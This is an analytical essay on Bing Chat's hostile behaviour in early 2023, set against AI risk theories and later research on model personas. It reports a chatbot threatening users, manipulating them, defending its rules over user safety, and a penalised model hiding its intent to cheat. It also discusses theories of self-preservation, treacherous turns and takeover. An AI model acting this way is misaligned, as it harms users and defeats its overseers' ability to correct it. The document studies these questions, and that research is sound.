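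The exchange began when Roose asked about the shadow self. Bing Chat searched the web for Jung's idea, and its summary of the results introduced anger, envy, violence and cruelty into the conversation. It first doubted that a chat mode had anything to hide, then suggested that its shadow self might be the part that wanted to see images or change its rules. It had mentioned images itself a few answers earlier, and Roose had asked about changing the rules. Roose repeated both wishes and asked it to be as unfiltered as possible. Bing Chat said that this was an experiment and not its real self, then gave a long list of things it was tired of.

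When Roose asked about destructive acts, the filter deleted the chatbot's answer and put a stock refusal in its place. McGregor presumes that this refusal became part of the text the model was continuing. If so, the model had to continue a conversation in which its character appeared to have refused, although a separate program had produced the refusal. After a second deletion, Roose asked why the chatbot had stopped. The model probably had no information about why the filter had deleted its answers. Its reply gave the kind of reason a person would give, that it had felt uncomfortable, and included a request to change the subject.

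Roose asked it, "as a friend", to keep going. The text now contained one speaker who had said no and another who was still pressing. The chatbot's reply echoed his phrase about being a friend and called him pushy or manipulative. The leaked rules mention users who try to "manipulate Sydney", so the idea was in the text before he typed anything. When he asked whether it really thought that of him, it said yes and told him to go away. He then apologised, saying that it was his first time chatting like this and that he might have been too forward. The chatbot apologised too, saying that it was also its first time and that it might have been too sensitive, and proposed starting over.

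Nearly every reply follows from the message before it, and none of the steps requires a grudge. Microsoft attributed such episodes partly to the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone, but that doesn't quite fit here, because Roose stayed courteous throughout. The model seems to have responded to the situation rather than the tone, since Roose kept pressing, however politely, after it refused.

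Roose's search brought in material about Jung, but a search for Bing Chat itself could bring in news stories describing Sydney as hostile, and a hostile line would then be a natural continuation. This may have happened with the AP reporter, whose chatbot complained about its press coverage, though nobody has published the search results it was working from. The news can't have started the trouble, because Deepa Gupta complained in November 2022 and the *Avatar* argument took place before newspapers had taken up the story.

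McGregor also ran a small experiment on ChatGPT to show how a strong pattern can override an instruction. He told it never to reply with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. Then he typed "Shave and a haircut...", the first half of a very old musical joke, and it replied "two bits" and apologised. A strong pattern could likewise override the hidden rules telling Sydney to be positive. But I think he goes too far in claiming that every response in Roose's transcript follows from the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of speech on the internet. The internet contains nearly every kind of speech, so he could have claimed this about nearly any transcript.

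The improvisation reading also helps make sense of Microsoft's other explanation, that sessions of 15 or more questions confused the model. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* describes this as the bot forgetting what it was trying to answer. As a conversation grows, the hidden rules make up a smaller share of the text. McGregor adds that such models can handle only a limited amount of text, and that a conversation as long as Roose's had probably pushed some of the text out. Length plausibly made the behavior worse, though it wasn't the whole cause.

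### The Waluigi effect

None of this explains why the character would be hostile rather than, say, dull. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) proposed that training a model to have some good quality makes the exact opposite easier to bring out. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games.

Nardo's post appeared on 2 March and uses Bing Chat's behaviour as part of its evidence, so it too explains that behaviour after the fact rather than predicting it. The idea is slightly older. According to Know Your Meme, janus was already arguing on 8 February that ChatGPT's restrictions naturally evoke a rebellious double. That argument was about ChatGPT, though, and Bing Chat had launched only the day before.

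Nardo gives three explanations for the effect. In ordinary text, rules tend to appear near examples of people breaking them. For example, a forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had such discussions. Reversing a character's traits also takes much less information than specifying them, so a model that has a detailed description of an obedient assistant needs little more to produce a disobedient one. Finally, stories that introduce a hero usually introduce the hero's opposite too.

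Nardo's more ambitious claim was that a long enough conversation would end up with Waluigi and stay there. A polite character is always polite, while a rude one may be polite for a while, from habit or as a pretence. One rude line is therefore enough to rule out Luigi, but Waluigi remains possible however many polite lines there are.

Commenters checked this with a toy example. Suppose Luigi is always polite, Waluigi is polite half the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each polite line is twice as likely to come from Luigi, so it halves the odds that the character is Waluigi. The chance that the next line will be rude is 1 in 4 at first, 1 in 6 after one polite line and 1 in 10 after two, and it keeps shrinking. Even in an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a rude line is only one half, because half the time the character is Luigi.

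A reply defended part of the argument by pointing out that the model can take only a limited stretch of text into account. If that stretch holds ten lines, ten polite ones bring Waluigi's probability down to 1 in 1,025, and it can't fall any further because older lines drop out. If Waluigi also stays rude once exposed, he will eventually take over, but that takes roughly another 2,000 lines on average. In this example the dangerous part of a conversation is the beginning, and one that has stayed polite for ten lines is nearly safe. Microsoft reported the opposite, with trouble starting after 15 questions. However, the example leaves out the user, who in most of the February cases was doing something to provoke Waluigi. Nardo conceded in the comments that the switch isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

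The evidence from Bing Chat is weaker than Nardo's post suggests. Nardo wrote that we never observe the chatbot switching back from rude to friendly. Roose's transcript, which had been public for two weeks by then, contains such a switch right after his apology. The search results that turned Sydney back into plain Bing are another counterexample.

Nardo also argued that RLHF cannot remove a deceptive Waluigi, who would behave well while people were rating him, and that it might even make chatbots worse. One objection was that if Microsoft had skipped RLHF, Bing Chat could hardly be evidence that RLHF does harm. Another was that if the Waluigi always behaves well during training, RLHF reinforces him no more than it reinforces the polite character. Nardo's post does not identify a step at which the Waluigi would become more likely relative to the polite character.

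I would keep the modest part of this explanation. A list of 38 rules for Sydney also describes fairly completely a Sydney who breaks them, and a model trained on human stories may easily continue that second character. But this explains only some of Sydney's recorded behavior. Sydney also declared its love to a married columnist, which isn't the opposite of anything in the rules.

### Does a printed threat imply anything?

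People argued under Hubinger's collection of screenshots about whether Sydney's threats meant anything if Sydney was a character. One commenter thought it was probably a mistake to call the examples misalignment. The commenter argued that when a model prints that its rules matter more than not harming you, this doesn't imply that it will try to harm you, that it has any rules, or that any computation inside it concerns you. The commenter thought output that caused harm, or was well designed to cause it, would be better evidence. Hubinger answered that he had picked the examples because Microsoft presumably didn't want its product to behave that way, which is true whatever was going on inside the model.

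Others thought that "doesn't imply" was too strong. People who aren't planning to kill you very rarely say that they are, so saying it should count as some evidence of intent. The reply was that actors playing villains say it too, and that real murderers mostly keep quiet. That is a good reply if we already know we are dealing with an actor. Another commenter, who would have bet fairly heavily against real intent behind the threats, objected that nobody had a principled way to distinguish a model that was making things up from one that was planning. I think this was the right position in February 2023. The role-play account was more likely to be correct, but its defenders treated it as already established.

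One participant proposed an experiment in which the user would tell Bing Chat that reading a certain actor's name would drive them to suicide, and later bring up prompt injection, a subject that reliably annoyed it. If the chatbot gave the name only after the provocation, it would have acted on its hostility rather than just expressed it. Somebody tried roughly this in about five conversations. In most of them the chatbot became annoyed, sometimes angry, and ended the conversation, but it never gave the name. Nobody else in the argument had done as much testing, but five informal trials can't establish much.

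Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of work on AI risk, also guessed in his blog post *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before rather than pursuing goals of its own. He added that acting out a story could be dangerous too. Bing Chat's threats were only text, but a model that can send email or spend money could act on them. One commenter pointed out that if such a model writes that it is thinking about ways to kill you, its next action has to fit with having just written that. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about fraud. Someone who had sent real money to a real account would find little consolation in knowing that the chatbot was only playing a con artist.

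Researchers had already built systems in which a language model writes a plan in ordinary words, breaks it into steps and passes them to software that controls a robot. In such a system, a violent sentence can be an instruction. A violent plan in plain English is at least easy to catch, because a second model can read every plan before the robot acts. But the commenter who raised this case noted that a second model would roughly double the computing cost, which gives a company a reason to leave it out, and thought the check would become less reliable as models grew more capable.

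So the role-play account is much more useful for understanding Bing Chat's mind, if it has one, than for judging its safety. On that account, we shouldn't infer a hidden schemer from a threat, but a system that produces threats may still be unsafe to connect to other systems.

### Experiments on newer models

In 2023, the evidence for the persona account came from transcripts and general facts about training. Researchers have since tested parts of the account on models they could retrain or examine internally.

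Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some recommending that AI rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect almost disappeared in a control experiment where the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

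The control suggests that the training did its damage by teaching the model what sort of character the assistant is, since one assistant is betraying its user and the other is helping a teacher. If insecure code did the damage by itself, the stated purpose shouldn't matter. The result may also explain why everyone met the same Sydney. Narrow training can shift the character in every later conversation, so Microsoft's training dialogues could have produced a threatening chatbot without containing any threats, though it is a guess whether anything like this happened.

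In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues studied the internal activity of smaller models. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions not to be, and recorded the activity in its network each time. The average difference gives a direction in the network that corresponds to the trait. Pushing the activity along that direction made the answers more malicious, and measuring it before the model replied helped predict how malicious the reply would be. The same method worked for flattery and for making up facts. This is evidence that a character can correspond to something measurable in the network, and isn't only a way for readers to describe the text.

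The closest experiment to Bing Chat's long conversations is in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues. They had three open models play 275 characters and found that, inside the network, the characters differed mainly in how far they were from the models' usual helpful assistant. In simulated long conversations, help with coding kept the models close to the assistant. Conversations that resembled therapy, or that turned to the nature of AI, moved them away from it, especially when the user pressed the model to reflect on itself. Roose's questions about Sydney's rules, feelings and shadow self were much like the ones that had this effect. When the researchers limited how far the network's activity could move from the assistant, the models gave about half as many harmful replies to prompts that assigned them a bad character, with little loss of ability.

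Drift of this kind fits Roose's two-hour conversation much better than the *Avatar* argument, which turned hostile within a few messages. The models measured were also probably trained far more thoroughly as assistants than Bing Chat was, so they had a stable character to drift away from, which Sydney may never have had. Finding a direction that predicts malicious text also doesn't establish whether the network is planning anything. Repeating the measurements on Sydney would require the network Microsoft was running in February 2023 and the full text it was continuing, including search results, and Microsoft has published neither.

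## Did Bing Chat do what theories of power-seeking AI had predicted?

The best-known warnings about AI concern systems that seek power because power helps with whatever else they are trying to do. In February 2023 Bing Chat talked about its own survival and threatened people who had exposed its rules, which looked to some readers like the behavior these warnings described. The resemblance may be superficial if the model was only playing a character. But several of the theories are precise enough to check once we work out what each one implies about a weak system like Bing Chat, which could only search the web and write replies.

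### Self-preservation as a means to an end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and in a conference talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His argument did not depend on what the goal was or how the system was programmed. His example was a robot built to win at chess. If someone turns the robot off, it wins no more games, so by its own standard almost anything is better than being turned off. Extra computers and better software would help it win. If someone changed its goal to include checkers, it would win fewer games of chess, so it also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal.

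Omohundro called these tendencies drives. He expected them to appear in any sufficiently advanced system, without anyone programming them in, unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. He warned that without careful design, even the chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

Omohundro also thought such systems would become more consistent over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for every trip and never ending up better off. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such loops in its preferences, and he thought it would end up with a single consistent ranking of outcomes, which economists call a utility function.

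Omohundro was less clear about which systems he meant. He spoke of "sufficiently powerful" systems, then said that these included all the ones discussed at the conference, though none of those can have been very powerful in 2008. He probably meant that those designs would develop the drives as they learned and improved themselves. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, took him to mean AI systems of the kind we already have and criticised him on that basis. Bing Chat is a fair test of the theory only on that reading.

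Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims, because those aims would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Survival is one such aim for any agent whose goal lies partly in the future. Another is keeping the goal unchanged, which Bostrom thought was more fundamental than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to care about any particular copy.

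An agent has to recognise these reasons before it can act on them, and Bostrom thought that smarter agents were more likely to recognise them. He therefore wrote mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence that would reason about means and ends far better than any human, and his thesis implies very little about a weak system.

He added a claim about timing in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. If an AI understands that its makers would dislike its goals and can still shut it down, it will cooperate, and it will do so more skilfully as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it has no more reason to cooperate, and it strikes "without warning or provocation". Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. He also described a version in which the weak AI behaves well without pretending. An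 AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy might sincerely give good answers and earn money until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

### Where a machine would get a goal

These arguments start from a system that already has a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors asked how a trained network might acquire a goal that nobody had chosen for it. (Hubinger later collected many of the Bing Chat screenshots.) They compared training to evolution. Natural selection favours whoever leaves the most descendants, but it produced people who want food, comfort and company, and who use contraception. Those wants were correlated with having descendants in the conditions where they evolved. Training might similarly produce a network that pursues something that was only correlated with good scores.

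In the worst case, the network would understand that it was in training, expect the training to end, and care about what happened afterwards. It would then have a reason to earn good scores so that nobody changed its goal. Synthesis AI, in a blog post on the idea, calls this a tall order because the model must grasp what its trainers want, notice that its own goal differs, work out how to avoid modification, and keep this up while training is altering it.

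A weaker system with the wrong goal couldn't do any of this. It would pursue its goal openly, and the fault would show whenever conditions differed enough from training that pursuing the goal no longer produced a good score. Hubinger's theory therefore allows for a weak system that visibly misbehaves, which Bostrom's treacherous turn does not.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of worry to the way companies were beginning to train their models. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she imagined a company that trains one very capable model on a wide variety of computer tasks by trial and error, with people rating the results and rewarding good ones. The raters sometimes reward work that only looks good, so the model earns the most reward by doing whatever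 they will like and deceiving them where they won't notice. A model that understands its situation could learn to do this while looking well behaved throughout. Once many copies of it were doing important work and the company could no longer correct them, they might do better by taking control.

Cotra also considered what would happen if developers caught the model misbehaving early and penalised it. The penalty might make the model honest or teach it to be more patient. A later experiment suggests that the second outcome is a real possibility. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports that an OpenAI model penalised for stating its intention to cheat kept cheating but stopped stating that intention.

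### Resemblances in the record

Bing Chat came closest to what these theories predicted in its conversation with Marvin von Hagen, the student who had published its rules. It called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality" and said its rules were more important than his safety. Bostrom calls keeping one's goals unchanged "goal-content integrity", and Bing Chat seemed to be defending its instructions in similar language.

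A simpler explanation is that Bing Chat was playing the character described in the leaked rules, who keeps them confidential. A model can play such a character, and object to a leak, without reasoning about means and ends. Publishing the rules also didn't change them, so an agent that cared only about keeping its goals intact would have had no obvious reason to object to von Hagen publishing them, although it might have worried that the leak would help people get around the rules.

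That same evening, Bing Chat told Kevin Roose that its shadow self might want to change the rules. An agent of the kind Omohundro described would have guarded its rules in both conversations. Each answer fit what the user had been asking about, so the conversation probably determined what the chatbot said it wanted. These changes are also hard to explain by a single learned goal of the kind Hubinger and his co-authors described. The long conversations were probably unlike most of the chatbot's training, so such a fault could have appeared. But the chatbot wrote that it wanted to protect its rules, to be free of them, and to be loved by a newspaper columnist. A reader could invent a goal that covers all three, such as keeping the user emotionally involved, but only after seeing the transcripts.

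The theories are mainly about what a system does, and Bing Chat did very little, though it had some means to act. It was talking to a great many people, any of whom could have run a program or sent a message for it. It could also search the web, so an agent that wanted to outlast its session could have asked users to post notes for later sessions to find. None of the conversations described so far contains a sustained attempt to do anything like this, or to acquire money, computers or copies of itself. Microsoft's unpublished logs might contain one, but if the system had seriously pursued resources through a million testers, there would probably be some trace of it in what they posted.

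The destructive acts that Bing Chat listed for Roose included hacking and manipulating people. These resemble the chess robot's acts, but Roose had requested them as fiction. When Seth Lazar posted his recording of the chatbot's threats, he wrote that it was threatening to kill him for exposing "its plans" to Roose. The only plans in the published accounts of Roose's conversation are the acts that Roose had asked the chatbot to imagine.

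Bing Chat's declarations of love look more like the pursuit of a goal, because it returned to them after Roose changed the subject. Declaring love could help a machine recruit a human accomplice. As reported, though, Bing Chat didn't ask Roose for anything that would have given it more power.

Because Bing Chat imitated text it was trained on, any resemblance between its words and the theories is also weaker evidence for them. Omohundro's paper had been on the web since 2007, so the training data may have included the theory.

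### The wrong kind of emotion

Bostrom's 2012 paper opens with a warning against attributing human motives to machines. He wrote that people ascribe minds to "very dumb systems" such as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. He saw no reason for an artificial mind to care about its reputation or resent anyone, as a member of a social species might. He thought it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach than one with humanlike values and dispositions.

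Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" argued that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. The reverse was true of Bing Chat. Its engineers unintentionally made a chatbot that sounded jealous and resentful and complained about its press coverage, and they would have struggled to give it a lasting goal like counting sand. Bostrom did expect humanlike motives in an AI made by copying a human brain in detail. A model trained on human writing is perhaps very slightly similar to such an AI, but instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect wounded pride.

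In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had objected that real AI systems would not be random picks from all possible minds. People would build and teach them, and their interactions with people would shape them. He found this reassuring. His description fits Bing Chat better than the sand-counting AI does, but the behavior Bing Chat had picked up from people included holding grudges.

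### Could the threats have been a deterrent?

One exception in Omohundro's talk fits open threats better than the rest of his theory does. He credited it to Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model. An agent in a conflict may benefit from giving itself a desire for revenge and telling its opponents about it. If they believe that it will retaliate even when doing so harms it, they will leave it alone. Bing Chat's promise not to harm von Hagen unless he harmed it first has this form.

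But a deterrent works only if the threat is credible, and Bing Chat had no evident way to carry out its threats or even to remember them once the session ended. The threats did not stop von Hagen from posting the conversation.

### Hostile while weak

Of these predictions, the treacherous turn matches Bing Chat's behavior least. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates it with Shakespeare's King Lear, who divides his kingdom according to how much each of his daughters claims to love him. Two of them flatter him, then turn on him once they have the land. Bing Chat, by contrast, threatened users openly, before it had gained any power.

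Bostrom described an AI that becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning or provocation. Bing Chat never struck, but it gave plenty of warning, usually after some provocation. It also behaved a good deal worse than ChatGPT despite running on a more capable model, an early GPT-4, though the difference in training may explain that.

Defenders of the theories reply that Bing Chat was never the kind of system the theories were about. *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, a post from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that instrumental convergence applies to systems that have goals in a fairly strong sense and make plans to reach them, and that Bing Chat probably didn't. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on whether AI systems would fake good behaviour, applies similar conditions to concealment. People usually shut down or modify an AI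 they find to be misaligned, so a misaligned AI that wants to avoid this will generally try to hide its misalignment. An AI that has no such wish, or can't see that being found out would lead to shutdown or modification, has no reason to hide anything.

Bostrom can fairly use this defence, because he said in 2012 that he was writing mainly about superintelligent agents. Omohundro has a weaker claim to it, because he told researchers that a chess robot would resist being turned off.

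But if the theories cover only systems that can plan and conceal, Bing Chat could not have confirmed them either, however menacing it sounded. Someone who cites Sydney's threats as proof that Bostrom was right, and then excuses the lack of concealment because Sydney was too simple to conceal anything, is relying on two different theories. The 80,000 Hours post also says in a footnote that its author isn't sure what it means for a system to have goals, and that this vagueness is a reason to doubt the instrumental convergence argument as a whole.

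### Bostrom's story about early accidents

Another passage in *Superintelligence* comes closer to what happened, although it is more about people's reactions to AI than about AI itself. Bostrom imagines a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone that fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the software. Some people call for regulation, others want smarter systems, and a few predict catastrophe. Engineers improve the systems, accidents become rarer, and the public concludes, "The smarter the AI, the safer it is." A laboratory later builds a far more general AI that does well on all its tests. Anyone who still objects has a record of false alarms, and the researchers let the AI out, after which it turns on them.

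The early part of Bostrom's story resembles what happened with Bing Chat, with a public failure, an argument about what it meant, and a repair. But the accidents in his story come from poor judgement, which more intelligence would cure. Bing Chat's trouble was mostly how it spoke to users, and Microsoft's quick fix was to shorten conversations. The story gave readers no reason to expect a hostile chatbot in particular.

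People have also repaired nearly every technology after early accidents, and their growing confidence in it was often justified, as it was with airliners. Bostrom's story differs in its ending, where the confidence proves fatal, and we can't infer that ending from an episode at the beginning.

He also suggested that an AI might malfunction on purpose, in some interesting or reassuring way. It might expect its makers to replace it with a similar system with similar goals, and accept being shut down so that they would trust the replacement. Fitting Bing Chat to this idea requires assuming that the model foresaw Microsoft's investigation and its effect on later products, though in the *Avatar* argument it couldn't keep track of what year it was. If a theory allows for both good behaviour and reassuring bad behaviour, it is also hard to think of anything a weak system could do that would count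 against it.

### A stumble instead of a turn

A rival idea, the "sordid stumble", holds that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it is clever enough to hide them, giving people a chance to correct it. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on a forum where people discuss AI risk, gives this name to an argument by Goertzel.

Goertzel argued something somewhat different, which he called the Value Learning Thesis, in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The thesis concerns a system that grows from below human intelligence to the human level while people teach it human values consistently and thoroughly, in real situations. The system has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. Goertzel wrote that such a system will very likely come to act on those values sincerely, because human values are complicated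 and learning to have them is easier than learning to fake them, which he compared to keeping up a web of lies.

Bing Chat wasn't the kind of well-taught machine that Goertzel's claim is about. The abstract of the journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, says that the teaching should be interactive and happen as the system's intelligence increases. Bing Chat's model was taught how to behave only in a short stage at the end of its training. Its bad behaviour is therefore not evidence for or against Goertzel's claim.

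The essay also discusses an argument by Richard Loosemore that describes something closer to a stumble. Bostrom's critics often ask how an AI could be clever enough to take over the world and still think that by "happiness" its makers meant electrodes in people's brains. Loosemore argued that a machine that interpreted one instruction so strangely would interpret all its instructions that way. It might, for example, write a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one, so people would notice the fault long before the machine was dangerous.

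Bing Chat's faults did show early, but not in every response. It gave Roose a sensible guide to buying a rake in the middle of its declarations of love. A tester who had asked only about rakes, or about planning a school attack as Microsoft's own team did, could have missed the fault. This is a problem for Loosemore's argument, which relies on faults being spread evenly enough for ordinary tests to find them.

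On the surface, the stumble still describes the episode better than the turn does. The system was weak, it said alarming things, and its makers restricted it before it had done much harm. But a stumble exposes bad values, and if the chatbot was playing a character when it made the threats, it may have had no bad values to expose. It is also unclear how much the episode should reassure us about later systems. Bostrom and supporters of the stumble can agree that a badly aligned AI might pass through a stage when it can't yet hide its goals. They disagree about how long that stage would last and how obvious the signs would be. A single chatbot that may not have had goals is very little evidence about either.

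According to LessWrong's page, stumbles should be less likely if many different tasks reward a system for being more capable in general but few reward it for having the same goals as people. Bing Chat could search, summarise, translate and argue, but it was much less reliable at behaving decently. So although the episode looks like a stumble, it slightly supports one of the conditions under which stumbles should be rare.

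### Karnofsky's verdict

Holden Karnofsky had been writing about the dangers of AI before Bing Chat appeared. *The AI Risk Spectrum* credits a 2022 piece of his with the point that an AI with bad goals would undermine them by revealing them while people could still shut it down. He later asked whether Bing Chat was the first sign of the risks he had written about, and answered "yes and no".

The "no" is the more useful half of Karnofsky's answer, because he could have claimed that Bing Chat confirmed his own warnings. He had warned that ambitious training by trial and error could lead systems to develop goals of their own, but as far as he understood how Microsoft had trained Bing Chat, that training left little room for this. His best guess about the training matched Gwern's, and he thought the problem could be easy to fix. He also did not think Bing Chat posed even a remote risk of global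 catastrophe. He had no access to Bing Chat and was relying on tweets and articles, so this was an informed guess.

If Gwern was right, ChatGPT was at least as likely as Bing Chat to be an early relative of the system in Cotra's argument, though few people noticed this in February 2023. Cotra and Karnofsky thought the danger came roughly from training by trial and error, and RLHF is a kind of trial and error. On Gwern's account, Bing Chat had little or no RLHF, while ChatGPT, the politer of the two, had a good deal. Both were far less capable than the model Cotra described.

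Karnofsky based his "yes" on how little anybody understood these models. Companies were racing to build larger ones without knowing what went on inside them, and no one could clearly explain why Bing Chat behaved as it did. This bears on the older theories because a treacherous turn is possible only if developers can't tell what their system is aiming at, and Bing Chat had just surprised Microsoft. So it supports the argument's premise that developers may not know what they have built, but not the premise that the system seeks power.

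Karnofsky also expected the chatbot to become less strange over time, and warned that this "might even provide false reassurance". This forecast closely resembles Bostrom's story about accidents. It is also convenient for someone who believes the warnings, because it means that successfully fixing the chatbot will not count as evidence against the warnings.

### The theories against the four tests

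All these ideas appeared before February 2023, so only the other three tests can distinguish between them. On the last test, Goertzel's objection to instrumental convergence is hard to answer. Bostrom wrote that a "wide range" of goals would lead agents to seek the same means, and Goertzel asked whether that meant 90 per cent of goals, 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Goertzel thought the treacherous turn was possible but not especially likely, and proposed that researchers find out when it happens by experimenting on AI systems below human level.

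| Theory | Did it name the behaviour? | Did it name the cause? | Did it say what would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic drives (Omohundro, 2008) | In part: resistance to shutdown, but through actions that Bing Chat never took | Pursuit of a goal, of which the record shows little sign | Not clearly, since "sufficiently powerful" has no fixed meaning |
| Instrumental convergence (Bostrom, 2012) | Only loosely, and mainly for superintelligent agents | The same as Omohundro's | No, because "wide range" has no number attached |
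| Treacherous turn (Bostrom, 2014) | No, weak systems behave well | Hidden goals, which nobody has shown | Not for weak systems, though Goertzel proposed experiments |
| Early accidents and repairs (Bostrom, 2014) | No, but it described a public failure and a repair | No, it blamed poor judgement | No |
| Learned goals (Hubinger and co-authors, 2019) | No, though it allows for open misbehaviour in unfamiliar conditions | Possibly, but no single goal fits the record | In principle, if researchers can look for goals inside a network |
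| Trial-and-error training (Cotra, 2022) | No, the model looks well behaved | Probably not, if Microsoft skipped RLHF | In part: it would fail if simple precautions reliably produced honest models |
| Sordid stumble | Loosely: bad values show early | Only if Bing Chat had bad values to show | Yes: a badly aligned AI that hid its values from the start |

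## Had anyone warned of this behaviour in language models?

Bostrom and Omohundro wrote about machines that pursue goals, and Bing Chat may not have been one. But it was certainly a program that predicts text, and by 2021 several groups of researchers had published warnings about such programs. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They deliberately left out any that depended on superintelligence or on abilities several years away. A search chatbot released fourteen months later was the kind of product they had in mind, so Bing Chat's simplicity does not excuse any failure to predict its behaviour.

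### Insults and threats

Weidinger and her co-authors classed each risk as either "observed" or "anticipated", and put toxic language among the observed ones. Their definition includes insults, threats and demeaning language, which covers much of what Bing Chat wrote. They illustrated each risk with a short invented exchange. In the one for toxic language, a user asks what to do tomorrow and gets slurs in reply. That question is about as harmless as asking Bing Chat where *Avatar* is showing.

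In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned that models trained on web text would pick up its abusive language. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They listed the harms that abusive output could do, including harm to the reputation of whichever organisation people took to be its source, as happened to Microsoft within a week of releasing Bing's chatbot.

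But both papers were mainly about a different kind of abuse. Their examples are mostly slurs and hate speech, and the expected victims are members of the groups being insulted. Sydney insulted individuals over something they had just typed, usually in clean language. A list of banned words would not catch "You have not been a good user", and Bender and colleagues did point out that such lists miss much online abuse. Still, a company that based its tests on these two papers would probably have looked for racism and violence. Bing's filter seems to have had similar priorities, since it deleted Roose's list of destructive acts but left the reproaches on the screen.

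*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), a paper about chatbots in particular, came closer. It cites a 2018 study by Cercas Curry and Rieser of how chatbots respond to abusive users. Even models trained on cleaned-up data could seem flirtatious, and sometimes they reacted with "counter-aggression". This finding about chatbots' conduct in conversation came nearly five years before Sydney. However, the users in that study were abusive, whereas the man who asked Sydney about *Avatar* had only disagreed with it, correctly.

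The finding also suggests that rude training data doesn't fully explain why a chatbot is rude. Dinan and colleagues blamed both the data and the way developers evaluated chatbots. The usual measures were how human or engaging a chatbot seemed, and none took safety into account. In its hidden rules, Microsoft also asked for "engaging" answers. A quarrel can be engaging, but there is no evidence that Microsoft trained its chatbot on any measure that rewarded quarrels.

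### Why a model gets the year wrong

False claims were the easiest part to foresee. Weidinger and colleagues explain that a language model learns how likely a sentence is, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. A model trained only on the statements that Leila owns a car and Max owns a cat may give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", even if both statements are true. Other sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true at one time and false at another, and the training text doesn't indicate which time applies. They concluded that even powerful models would make false claims and that larger models would not fully solve the problem.

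The argument about likely sentences explains Bing Chat's mistake about the *Avatar* sequel well. It explains the switch to the wrong year less well, since the chatbot had just given the correct date, and it does not explain the demand for an apology. ChatGPT also made many false claims, but it seldom blamed users for disputing them.

### Manipulation without intent

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), an AI safety paper from DeepMind, probably contains the best description of Sydney's manner written before February 2023. It discusses systems that can act only by producing text. Earlier safety researchers had mostly imagined machines that act physically, and Kenton and his colleagues thought the field had underrated the harm a system could do by talking.

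They imagined a person who wants to do one thing and a machine that tries to get them to do another. The machine might flatter the person, make them feel guilty, gaslight them (make them doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the machine's), or threaten to stop talking to them. The *Avatar* argument contains something like all of these except flattery. Someone who read the list in March 2021 would have had a fairly good idea of what to look for.

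Kenton and his co-authors then gave a definition with three parts:

1. A person registers something that the language agent has communicated.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the agent.
3. The response comes about because the message bypassed the person's reasoning, or put them in a faulty state of mind, or made them face a cost for disobeying.

Intent was deliberately left off the list, because nobody knows how to establish whether a language model intends anything. This seems to allow us to call Bing Chat manipulative without settling what, if anything, it wanted.

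The behaviour doesn't quite meet the second condition, that the person's response benefits the agent. The *Avatar* user never gave in, and Roose tried to change the subject to rakes. Even if they had done what the chatbot was pressing for, it is hard to see how it would have benefited. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring benefit by the objective the developers trained the system on, or by a goal inferred from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. As far as anyone knows, Bing Chat was not being trained during its conversations, so an apology from the user would not have improved its score on a training objective. No single goal fits its behaviour across the published conversations either.

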